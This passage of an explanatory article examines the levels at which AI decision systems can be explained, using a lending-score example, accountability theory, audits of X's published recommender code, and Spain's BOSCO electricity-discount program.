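# Levels at which AI systems should be explained: source code, behaviour, design or deployment context

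## What are the levels at which an AI system can be explained?

Explaining an AI system means giving people an account of how it works or why it produced a particular result. Demand for such accounts grew as banks, welfare offices, police forces and online platforms began using software to make or assist decisions about people. Much of the disagreement since then is about whether an account should describe the program's instructions, its observable behaviour, the part learned from data, the designers' choices, or the organisation that uses the system.

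If a bank turns down a loan and the applicant asks why, a clerk could answer that the score was too low, that two missed payments lowered it, that people with similar records often failed to repay, that the bank wants to take fewer risks this year, or that nobody looked at the file before the letter went out. All five answers may be true. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the legal scholar and computer scientist Łukasz Górski (2026) gives a similar list for credit scores under European consumer law, which entitles borrowers to learn the "logic" of an automated assessment. He thinks "logic" could cover the fact that the lender used AI, the system's place in the lender's procedure, the data that went into it, the effect of those data in general or in one case, or the full set of formulas.

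The word "why" is also ambiguous. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the system, from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the applicant's finances. The answers can differ because a system may predict well from proxies. Kroll (2018), who argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, imagines a model that judges borrowers by the quality of their clothes. The correlation might be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. A truthful explanation of that model would mention the clothes but would not help the applicant understand their finances.

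### The parts of a lending system

Take a lender that scores applicants on three facts: income in thousands, years at the current address and number of missed payments. Its system computes

z = −1.0 + 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years at address − 0.8 × missed payments

and then turns z into an estimated probability of repayment:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The second formula converts any number z into a probability p between 0 and 1. A z of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a positive z gives more and a negative z gives less. The lender refuses when p is below 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30, one year at the address and two missed payments gets z = −0.9 and p ≈ 0.29, so the lender refuses.

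Statisticians call this method logistic regression. Górski counts it among the interpretable models, meaning that a person with some training can read the formula directly, and notes that financial institutions often favour simple models. Large neural networks cannot be read this way, so engineers use separate tools to explain them. The lender's formula has only three inputs and four learned numbers, so complexity is not the reason if people still disagree about what explains the refusal.

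Even this small system has several parts. The source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers or AI tools write. Here it is a few lines that take in the three facts, do the arithmetic and compare the result with a cut-off. The trained model is the part whose numerical settings, called parameters or weights, come from data. Its parameters are −1.0, 0.05, 0.2 and −0.8. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set these values by fitting the formula to records of past loans, the training data. The cut-off of 0.5 is configuration, a value outside the code that changes what the running system does. A manager could raise it to 0.6 without calling a programmer. The deployment context includes the lender's staff and rules, the people it scores and how they can appeal.

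A working system usually contains more than its model. Martens and colleagues point out that AI systems may combine several models, add logic that connects predictions to actions, and apply business rules such as blacklists. If the applicant were on the lender's blacklist, the system would refuse them whatever the value of p. Even an accurate account of the four numbers would then not explain the refusal.

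### Five levels, five questions

A level of explanation is the part or aspect of a system that an explanation describes. Five levels recur in the debate, and each is used to answer a different question.

| Level | Question | What an explanation of the refusal would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What instructions did the programmers write? | It would set out the lines that read the three facts, compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. |
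| Behaviour | How do the outputs depend on the inputs? | It would state how different facts would have changed the outcome, or how much each fact counted. |
| Trained model | What did training produce, and how does the system compute with it? | It would give the four learned numbers and show how they combined with this applicant's figures. |
| Design | Why did people build the system this way? | It would give the lender's reasons for predicting repayment, for using these three facts and for drawing the line at 0.5. |
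| Deployment context | What does the organisation do with the result? | It would say who acted on the score, whether an employee could overrule it and where the applicant can appeal. |

Training data and configuration have no separate row because they bear on more than one question. An explanation of the trained model covers how past loans led to a weight of −0.8, while an explanation of the design covers why the lender chose those loans or that cut-off. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations that also cover how training data produced the model, and finds that researchers have largely forgotten the second kind.

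The rows are not ranked. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, illustrates this with a system that predicts credit risk. One can ask whether the score reflects a borrower's risk of default, whether it works in the hands of loan officers and applicants, some of whom may try to game it, or whether lending as a whole treats disadvantaged groups unfairly. In Kroll's account, people tend to pick the unit that matches their training. Engineers look at the software and the engineering process, while people in policy discussions look at the company or agency and at overall outcomes. The two groups can then argue at length without noticing that they are discussing different things. Kroll adds that a judgment about the larger system may depend on measurements of the smaller one. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether the lender discriminates will probably need to know what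 the score does.

### One decision or the whole system

An explanation at any of these levels can be about this applicant or about applicants in general. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare a general explanation to an explanation of gravity or a cake recipe, which gives the rules without mentioning a particular falling object or cake. They argue that people who ask about a decision normally want the reasons for that outcome, so an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different-looking cases came out the same. In their example, a bank may properly let income decide a loan application, but people might object if it relied on income to different degrees in apparently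 similar cases.

Computer scientists call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the system's overall behaviour global. The most important factor can differ between the two. Górski describes a model that gives income half the weight overall, although credit history decides a particular case. Similarly, in the lender's formula, one missed payment changes z more than one year at an address or one thousand of income, yet missed payments contribute nothing to the score of an applicant who has never missed one.

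The more useful kind of explanation depends on what someone wants to challenge. An applicant who suspects that the lender recorded a payment wrongly needs the local explanation rather than a table of average weights. Someone who suspects that the lender turns away too many people from one district needs evidence about many decisions, because no single refusal letter would show the pattern, even if every letter were accurate.

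In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that officials should justify the government's AI systems as a whole, in language the public can follow and by standards set through politics. One of her examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence or grounds and did not explain how the tools entered into its decisions. Pamuk's argument implies that telling each student what to change to keep a visa would help that student, but would leave the policy's terms untouched and give the state more power over how people live.

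Her argument is strong when the complaint is about the policy, but it is less help to a student whom the tool has confused with someone else. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) quotes a statement of principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists. The statement encourages institutions to explain both the procedures an algorithm follows and the specific decisions made.

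### Explanation and justification

Pamuk asks for more than a description, because officials who defend a system must say why it is right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes its definitions from the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, says that an explanation identifies the main reasons or factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision is right and just. If a lender refuses someone credit, "two missed payments lowered the score" explains the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to show that missed payments are a lawful and reasonable ground for refusing credit, and that it applied the rule correctly to this applicant.

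Scholars differ on how closely explanation and justification are tied. *The Case Against Explainability* treats explanation as a component of justification. Górski separates them more sharply, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). He observes that people expect a judge to provide the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons beyond the expert's word, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to a similar standard.

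One weakness of the comparison is that if reasons need not reflect how the system reached its result, a lender can give respectable ones that played no part in it. Martens and colleagues give the example of a letter that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use that factor. A reader can detect this only by knowing something about how the model produced the score, so a justification has to be checked against an accurate explanation.

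The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas take a middle position, arguing that explanations of technical systems are necessary but not sufficient for judging them. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A model is inscrutable when people cannot make sense of its rules even if they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive when they can read the rules but cannot see why those rules should hold. The lender's formula is readable, and it adds 0.2 to z for every year at an address. It does not show why staying at one address should make someone more likely to repay. Most readers will suppose that settled people are more reliable, and they may be right, but nothing in the formula supports this.

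Selbst and Barocas argue that people use intuition to move from describing a model's rules to approving of them, usually without noticing, and that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns intuition would not suggest. Learning why a model has the rules it does requires asking how people developed it. In their view, existing law is concerned almost entirely with inscrutability, including the American duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records as still in force. This focus leaves out justification, which is what most people want from an explanation. The philosopher John Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether a decision is justified.

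### What accountability adds

Accountability adds an obligation to explanation, which can be accurate and even persuasive without obliging anyone to do anything. The usual starting point is a definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote about the European Union, not software. For Bovens, accountability ties an actor to a forum. The actor must explain what it did and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the reasons that AI models give for their outputs, still begins from this definition.

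In the lending case the actor is the lender, not the formula, because Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. The forum could be a court, a supervisory agency, an ombudsman or a journalist. Usually the lender first tells the forum what it did, the forum then questions the information or the conduct, and finally the forum passes judgement. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. They need not come from the forum, since an ombudsman may expose a fault that only someone else has the power to correct. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

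For the same reason, he distinguishes transparency from accountability. A lender that posted its formula on a website would be transparent, but it would not be accountable unless some particular body could question it and act on the answers.

Johnson, a philosopher of technology, thinks the debate about algorithms has concentrated on how opaque they are and neglected who must answer to whom. She also amends Bovens's account, which describes settled practices where both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation, because companies often deny owing one. She compares them to a manufacturer that refuses to tell residents which chemicals it releases into their water, on the grounds that no law requires it to. In her view, such a refusal does not show that accountability is absent, since public demands for an explanation can help create the duty to give one.

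Even a willing lender and an alert regulator need a standard to judge by. Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that the parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and that accountability cannot itself supply the standards. Kroll raises the same difficulty by asking whether the system follows the rules people set for it and whether those are the right rules. A regulator could confirm that the lender refused everyone below 0.5 and nobody above it, but that would not settle whether 0.5 is a fair cutoff.

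### From black boxes to doubts about code

The people who first called for automated decisions to be opened up mostly wanted to see how they worked inside. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, warned that programmers inevitably alter established rules when translating them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, extended the complaint to Silicon Valley and Wall Street, though he regarded transparency as only a first step.

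In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill covering city agencies that use algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to the Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, it would have required these agencies to publish the source code and to let members of the public submit data and see the output. Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, wrote that the bill would have reversed a long trend towards opacity.

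At the council's hearing that October, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich welcomed the aim. She said in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before the New York City Council* (2017) that publishing readable and complete code would be a significant step, but that the same algorithm can make different predictions, and different kinds of mistakes, after training on different data. She also doubted that self-testing would tell people much, because someone who enters her data and receives a score of 42 does not learn why she got it or how she could improve it.

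The version that the council passed in December dropped the code requirement and set up a task force, as Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017) reported. It became law in January 2018. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) required the task force to recommend a procedure by which a person could obtain an explanation of a decision "and the basis therefor". A separate clause covered whole systems and required recommendations on how the public could assess how each one works and how the city uses it.

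In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that do not depend on a system's internal logic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a later shift in transparency efforts away from disclosing code and data.

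Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the software. Citron was writing about systems in which programmers translated rules into code by hand, so the code contains the rule that decides the case. In a system like the lender's, the code contains the arithmetic, but the weights and the cut-off that led to the refusal may be stored elsewhere.

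## What can be learned from an AI system's source code?

Anyone who can read a program's source code can find out which facts it takes in and what it does with them, step by step. A programmer could write the lender's system in six lines:

```
weights = load("weights.json")
cutoff = load("cutoff.json")
z = weights[0] + weights[1]*income + weights[2]*years + weights[3]*missed
p = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
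if p < cutoff: refuse()
else: grant()
```

These lines show that the score depends on three facts, so the applicant's sex and postcode do not enter it directly. No step uses the reason for a missed payment, so a spell in hospital cannot count in an applicant's favour. But the weights and the cut-off are in separate files, so a reader cannot even tell from the code alone whether a missed payment lowers the score or raises it.

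Those files decide the case of the applicant with two missed payments, whom the lender refused. Suppose that training on other records had produced a weight of −0.3 on missed payments instead of −0.8 and left the other numbers as they were:

z = −1.0 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

That gives p ≈ 0.52, and the lender grants the loan. If a manager then raises the cut-off to 0.6, the applicant no longer qualifies.

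| Weight on missed payments | Cut-off | z | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.29 | Refused |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Granted |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Refused |

The six lines of code are the same in every row.

### When programmers write the rule by hand

In the hand-written systems that Citron described, reading the code can show whether the system follows the law. Suppose the law requires lenders to ignore missed payments more than six years old, and a programmer forgets to check the dates. Every applicant with an old missed payment then gets a score that is too low. Someone who compares the code with the law can find the omission in one reading and see that it affects all of these applicants. With only refusal letters to go on, they would need many of them to notice the pattern and still could not be sure of the cause.

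Kroll and colleagues cite Citron on systemic errors in automated decisions about who may receive federal benefits. Their argument against relying on code does not refute Citron's. They agree that a reader can learn a great deal from code about a program's inputs, outputs and general shape, but they doubt that publishing it will usually show that a decision process is fair.

### Why reading the code may not be enough

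The most common difficulty is the size of the code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in open-source software. Kroll and colleagues recount that the error remained for two years even though anyone could read the code. The best commercial tools for finding errors of that class missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they were built to detect. That error was accidental, but programmers can also hide things on purpose. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that pass visual inspection while, for example, miscounting votes.

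More readers or better tools would help with size. Kroll and colleagues also point to a limit that no tool can remove, which the mathematician H. G. Rice proved in 1953. Call a property of a program's behaviour nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that, for any nontrivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A program of two lines illustrates why:

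```
run(P)
refuse(applicant)
```

Here P can be any program that does not itself refuse anyone. The second line runs only if P finishes, so the whole program refuses the applicant if and only if P eventually stops. A tool that could always determine whether a program will refuse someone could therefore always determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program and every input, so the tool cannot exist.

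The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether somebody can check a given program. For example, anyone can see that the lender's six lines refuse an applicant exactly when p is below the cut-off. The theorem is also no reason to prefer testing a program to reading its code, because it applies equally to methods that run the program. Kroll and colleagues conclude from it that programmers who want others to be able to check a property should design the program to make that possible. Some programmers also supply a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify, that the program meets its specification. Aviation companies use such methods. Such a proof does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible.

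A program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code. Programs that draw random samples often use the time of day as a starting value, so the same program picks a different sample an hour later. The same line of code can do different things depending on the version of other software it calls. Machine learning systems depend even more on things outside the code, as the lender's weights show. Kroll and colleagues add that some systems update themselves after each decision, so a published rule is out of date before anyone has analysed it.

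Even if the lender releases complete and readable source code, the applicant can't be sure the lender actually ran it. Many American jurisdictions allow election officials to use only certified voting software, yet Kroll and colleagues report many cases in which someone replaced it with an updated, uncertified version to add functions or fix bugs. Logs are weak evidence of what ran, since whoever controls the computer can usually rewrite them. Checking is even harder when a program makes random choices. An agency that allocates visas by lottery could publish its whole program, run it a thousand times in private and announce the result it liked best, which would still be consistent with the code.

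Kroll and colleagues also think that publication is sometimes undesirable. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. Similarly, loan applicants could try to improve whatever a lender's formula measures. This worry is strongest for weak proxies. An applicant who learns that nice clothes raise the score can simply borrow a suit. If income raises the score, the applicant has to earn more, and the lender has no reason to object to that.

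### Proof without publication

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary as well as often insufficient, because an organisation can use cryptography to show that it applied a fixed rule without revealing the rule. Their method works as follows for the lender.

1. Before accepting applications, the lender computes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, meaning the code, the four weights and the cut-off. A commitment is a short string of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the contents from it, and the lender cannot swap in different contents later. The lender publishes it somewhere that fixes the date.
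2. When someone applies, the lender makes one commitment to the facts it used about that person and another to the result.
3. The lender then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true while revealing nothing more. The statement here is that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed facts, gives the sealed result.
4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof. They also check that the lender used the same commitment to the rule for everybody.
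5. If the applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to hand over the rule, the facts and the keys that open the commitments. Anything the lender altered in the meantime will fail to match.

With commitments alone, a lender could seal nonsense and refuse to open it. The proof prevents this, because nonsense would not produce the sealed result. A lottery can also record a starting number, called a seed, from which the program computes all its random values. If the organiser cannot control the seed, it cannot keep drawing until the person it prefers wins.

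The same technique can establish facts about the rule itself. A lender could prove, for example, that an applicant's score would have been the same if the applicant were of the opposite sex. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for the basic guarantee that the organisation announced a rule in advance and applied it consistently. The proof does not show that the rule is a good one or that the facts were correct. If an applicant's file contains someone else's missed payments, the lender could unjustly refuse the applicant and still produce a valid proof that it followed its rule.

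The method shows the applicant that the lender had a rule and followed it, but not what the rule was, so it explains very little. It is more useful to a regulator who suspects favouritism than to a borrower who wants reasons. It also has to be built into the system from the start, so it cannot help much with software that agencies and banks already use.

The scheme can in principle cover trained models, since the lender can seal the learned weights together with the code and make a new commitment after each round of training. Kroll and colleagues write that modern zero-knowledge techniques can be applied to any code, but warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. A proof has to cover every step of the computation. The lender's formula needs about ten steps, while a large neural network can need billions for a single output, so proving each of its decisions may be impractical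 for a company.

### X opens its recommender

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023, so readers can compare these arguments with a system that hundreds of millions of people use. The releases differ considerably, and a finding about one may not be true of the next.

In March 2023 the company published much of the code that finds, ranks and filters posts. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The release made public an important design choice, the method for scoring posts. A trained model predicts how likely the user is to like a post, repost it, reply to it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the published weights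 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, reported that the release omitted or abstracted key parameters, feature sets and model weights. The weights for replies and likes came from an accompanying text file, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that platforms change such numbers often. X had already changed the file once by the time that analysis appeared.

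A smaller update followed in July 2023. In September 2025, X made a major update that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195 in a single step. This version connected the feed to Grok, the large language model from Musk's AI company.

In January 2026 X published its code again, rewritten and in a separate repository. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on the changes. The new system ranks posts with a model built on Grok's design, but Li and Gao note that it still adds up weighted predictions. In the notes to a May release, X (2026) announced a runnable version of the whole process by which the model produces its predictions. X did not release the ranking weights it uses in production until August.

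### Walking backwards through 615,000 lines

In November 2026, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen published an audit of the September 2025 version. Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that one did not concern a recommender system.

X's repository has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer judged it unrealistic to read from the bottom up, so they used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X described as active or new, then started at the code that assembles the user's timeline and followed its connections to each of those components. If the timeline never called a component, they set it aside. For the rest, they followed every signal upstream until they either found its source in the repository or ran out of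 published code, which they recorded as a dead-end.

They also sorted the components by how much a reader can find out about them.

| Class | What the reader can find out | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and the numbers it uses | The formula that scales an account's reputation to a range of 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses when it runs | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
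| III, interface only | That the system calls another service, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" content |

Bekavac and Mayer trace one post through the pipeline to show how the classes work together. The post is a reply by someone the viewer does not follow, and its author has a blue checkmark, which users can buy.

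1. The system collects the reply from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. Values outside the code determine which sources run and how much each contributes (class II), and several of them query indexes that X has not published (class III).
2. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. The programmers wrote these rules into the code (class I).
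3. Other services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post suits the viewer and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (class III).
4. A ranking model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement (class III). The system multiplies the predictions by weights and adds them up, and the weights are not in the code (class II). It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the original score. Both factors are default values that X can override.
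5. If X has enabled them, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. A reader can follow the filters (class II) but not the labelling (class III).
6. The system puts the surviving posts together with advertisements and other modules in fixed positions (class I). One of these is a row of videos, from a product whose code is missing altogether (class IV).

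Only the age limit and the layout are fully inspectable steps. The author would have to look almost entirely elsewhere to learn why the reply did well or badly.

The audit lists 13 dead-ends. Five concern ranking: the Navi model, an alternative model called Phoenix, the scores for how well posts match a viewer's interests, the settings and data behind the reputation score, and the production values of 30 ranking weights. Three concern Grok: the prompts and model that produce its labels, the definitions of those labels, and the identities of its topic categories. Four are a table of evergreen content, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the non-blue verification badges, and the missing video product. The last is the set of switches that determine which of these parts run.

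The 30 weights are the clearest example. All of them appear in the code with a default value of 0.0. Run as published, the program would multiply every prediction by zero and give every post the same base score. A reader can therefore list the kinds of behaviour that X's system predicts, but can't tell which of them raise a post's score.

Grok's labels may also be hard to reproduce, a problem that publishing more would not entirely solve. In the 2023 version, conventional classifiers made many safety decisions, and a researcher with access to one could expect it to label the same post the same way each time. A language model may label the same post differently on another run. X stores each label and the feed uses the stored version, so an auditor who repeats the labelling may not get the label that the feed used. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors will need the prompts and the stored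 outputs as well as code.

Bekavac and Mayer's audit could have missed an important component that X never mentioned, because they used X's public statements to choose which components to follow. They established which parts of the published code connect to each other, but could not observe what X runs. By the time the audit appeared, X had published a different repository, which they did not examine. They explain that they had begun before the new one came out and that X's help pages still referred to the older one.

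### What only the code could show

The release had some value despite the 13 dead-ends, because some of what Bekavac and Mayer found could not have come from observing the feed.

Grok can label a post by political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as used only for metrics, and the auditors found no filter, ranking factor or model input in the release that relies on it. The system can also count how many left-labelled and right-labelled posts it has served and log the counts with the viewer's user ID, although this logging is off by default. Because the label does not change what anyone sees, test accounts could not have revealed it. Bekavac and Mayer cannot say whether X switched the logging on or what it did with the counts. But they can now ask the company a precise question, and researchers with access rights under the EU's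 Digital Services Act could request the answer.

The history of the repository was useful too. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By September 2025 that step had been removed, and checkmark status had become one of the inputs to the ranking model, where it could raise a score, lower it or have no effect. An outside observer might have noticed that paying accounts did well in both years, but only the code shows that the company's programmers wrote the advantage in by hand in 2023 and that any later advantage had to arise in some other way.

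Old code can also mislead. The September 2025 release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the feed no longer used. The auditors counted 36 parameters in those pipelines' files that the current code does not define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. A journalist who searched the repository for "competitor" could have reported that X suppresses its competitors. Bekavac and Mayer say their own method would have produced similar findings if they had not checked whether the running feed could reach the code.

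Researchers in critical code studies, a humanities field, read programs much as critics read other texts, looking for the assumptions their writers put into them. The media theorist David Berry is one of the better-known names in the field. X's code contains many names and comments that can be read this way. For example, one label scores posts for "slop", and the Phoenix model counts taking a screenshot as a positive sign. Bekavac and Mayer describe an earlier study by Matthew Weber and Allie Kosterich, who examined 59 open-source news apps and showed how editorial decisions had become routines for filtering and sorting. Such a reading can establish that somebody made a choice, but the choice may have had no effect. A name is also poor evidence of what a component does, and the release does not define "slop".

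Code also lets researchers rebuild part of a system and change it. Li and Gao did this with the 2023 ranker to find out why posts from unreliable sources spread so well. They suspected the cause was that the ranker scores a post by adding up the weighted probabilities of different reactions. In an example with invented probabilities, a post with a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 10% of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.37. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 15% and 35%, scores about 0.39. The second post ranks higher although very few people will reply to it, because the likely reposts and likes make up for the missing replies.

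In Li and Gao's data on the 2024 American election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Li and Gao simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. Adjusting the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations narrowed the gap considerably, and this result held in 46 further checks.

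This diagnosis is more specific than anyone could make from the feed alone, but it concerns a reconstruction. Li and Gao had no access to X's production logs. They also assume that the 2023 rules still governed posts in 2024, although Musk had said at the first release that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The simulation shows what a formula like X's can do, but showing how much of the actual spread that formula caused would require data from X.

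A feed can also lean politically for a reason that neither the formula nor the code would reveal. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a German media research institute's response to the January release, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his political views into the algorithm. If populist posts attract the most reactions and the model has learned to favour whatever attracts reactions, the feed will favour populist posts even if no one programmed it to. The institute did not demonstrate this from the model, but its argument explains why finding no political instructions in the code would not rule out political bias.

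### The weights of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 X released source code with the working ranking weights that earlier versions lacked. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian security news site, reports that the release also includes the code that filters posts, and calls it far more substantial than earlier ones. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, confirms that it covers the system for filtering problematic content.

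In Bekavac and Mayer's terms, publishing production weights moves that part of a recommender from class II to class I. Outsiders could now see what X rewards. Antipov reports that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as a like, and Li and Gao report that the weight on a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. But these numbers belong to the rewritten system, and they cannot simply replace the zeros in the audited code, because the model that makes the predictions has also changed.

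Each ranking weight multiplies a predicted probability, so a post does not gain a fixed number of points each time somebody copies its link. To explain why one post ranked above another for a particular viewer, a reader would also need the model's predictions for that viewer and both posts. The ranking weights also don't explain why Grok labelled a post as spam.

Published weights make changes visible, at least while X keeps publishing them. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the releases, lists five successive values for the weight on the prediction that a viewer will mark a post as "not interested". The weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. This is one enthusiast's record, but anyone with the repository can check it. The thread is mostly advice on how to gain reach, which is how Kroll and colleagues expected people to use published rules.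 It also describes a new label for posts that push people to reply. X would stop counting the predicted replies to posts with this label.

It is unclear whether the system X published is the one it runs. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to verify that the live system matches it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, observed that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Outside verification would address the uncertainty, but without it the August weights are X's own account of its system, more detailed than a press release and easier to disprove if false.

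### AI tools as code readers

Language models can now do part of the work of reading source code. Kroll and colleagues had human readers and older scanning tools in mind when they wrote that even experts struggle to understand what software will do. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to find definitions in X's repository and trace references from file to file, then checked every claim about the code themselves against an archived copy. This allowed two people to complete a kind of audit that they describe as long close to infeasible. Mick also uses Claude to read each new release, and the December one ran to 211 files and 15,000 new lines.

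These cases suggest that the size of a codebase is a weaker objection than it was in 2016, but neither Bekavac and Mayer nor Mick measured how much time the tools saved or how often they made mistakes. The human checking also matters when a repository contains dead code that looks much like live code.

Even a faster reader cannot see a file that the company has withheld. Mick reports in a thread that the last switch for the new label on reply-seeking posts is missing from the public code. Mick bets that the switch is on because everything around it is on.

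## When has access to source code helped to hold someone to account?

X chose what to publish, but people who want to challenge a decision about benefits, medical care or criminal evidence usually have to fight to get the code. In Spain, the fight over a program called BOSCO lasted seven years and reached the Supreme Court.

### A program that decides who gets a discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Electricity suppliers handle the applications, but BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry in charge of energy, determines who qualifies. The Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), sets out the procedure.

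1. The applicant sends the supplier a form and supporting documents.
2. The supplier enters the household's details in BOSCO.
3. BOSCO checks the application against the eligibility rules, using government databases that hold tax and social security records.
4. The supplier sees a green or a red flag, which it has to follow, and tells the applicant the result.

Unless BOSCO was unable to complete the check, a red flag comes without reasons, and the applicant has no other way to learn them.

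The rules themselves are public. Most applicants qualify only if their income is below a ceiling, which can be higher for larger households and for people in certain circumstances, such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income. BOSCO's programmers had to turn these rules into code, as programmers did for the hand-written systems that Citron described.

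Far fewer people receive the discount than qualify for it. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by a European group that campaigns for free software, reports close to 1.5 million approvals and an estimated 4.5 million people who met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Neither gap measures BOSCO's mistakes. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports over half a million rejected applications and attributes some of them to the program, but adds that other people may never have heard of the discount or may have given up on the paperwork.

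### What Civio learned without the code

Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, already knew the eligibility rules well. In 2018 it had worked with Spain's competition regulator, CNMC, on an online tool that told people whether they were entitled to the discount (CNMC, 2018). Several people whom BOSCO had rejected contacted Civio, including a retired widow who had applied on the basis of low income. According to FSFE, her status entitled her to the discount even if she earned too much to pass the means test, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also found that the program asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require.

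Civio found both faults without seeing the code. It wanted the code partly because it could not tell from individual complaints how many other faults there were.

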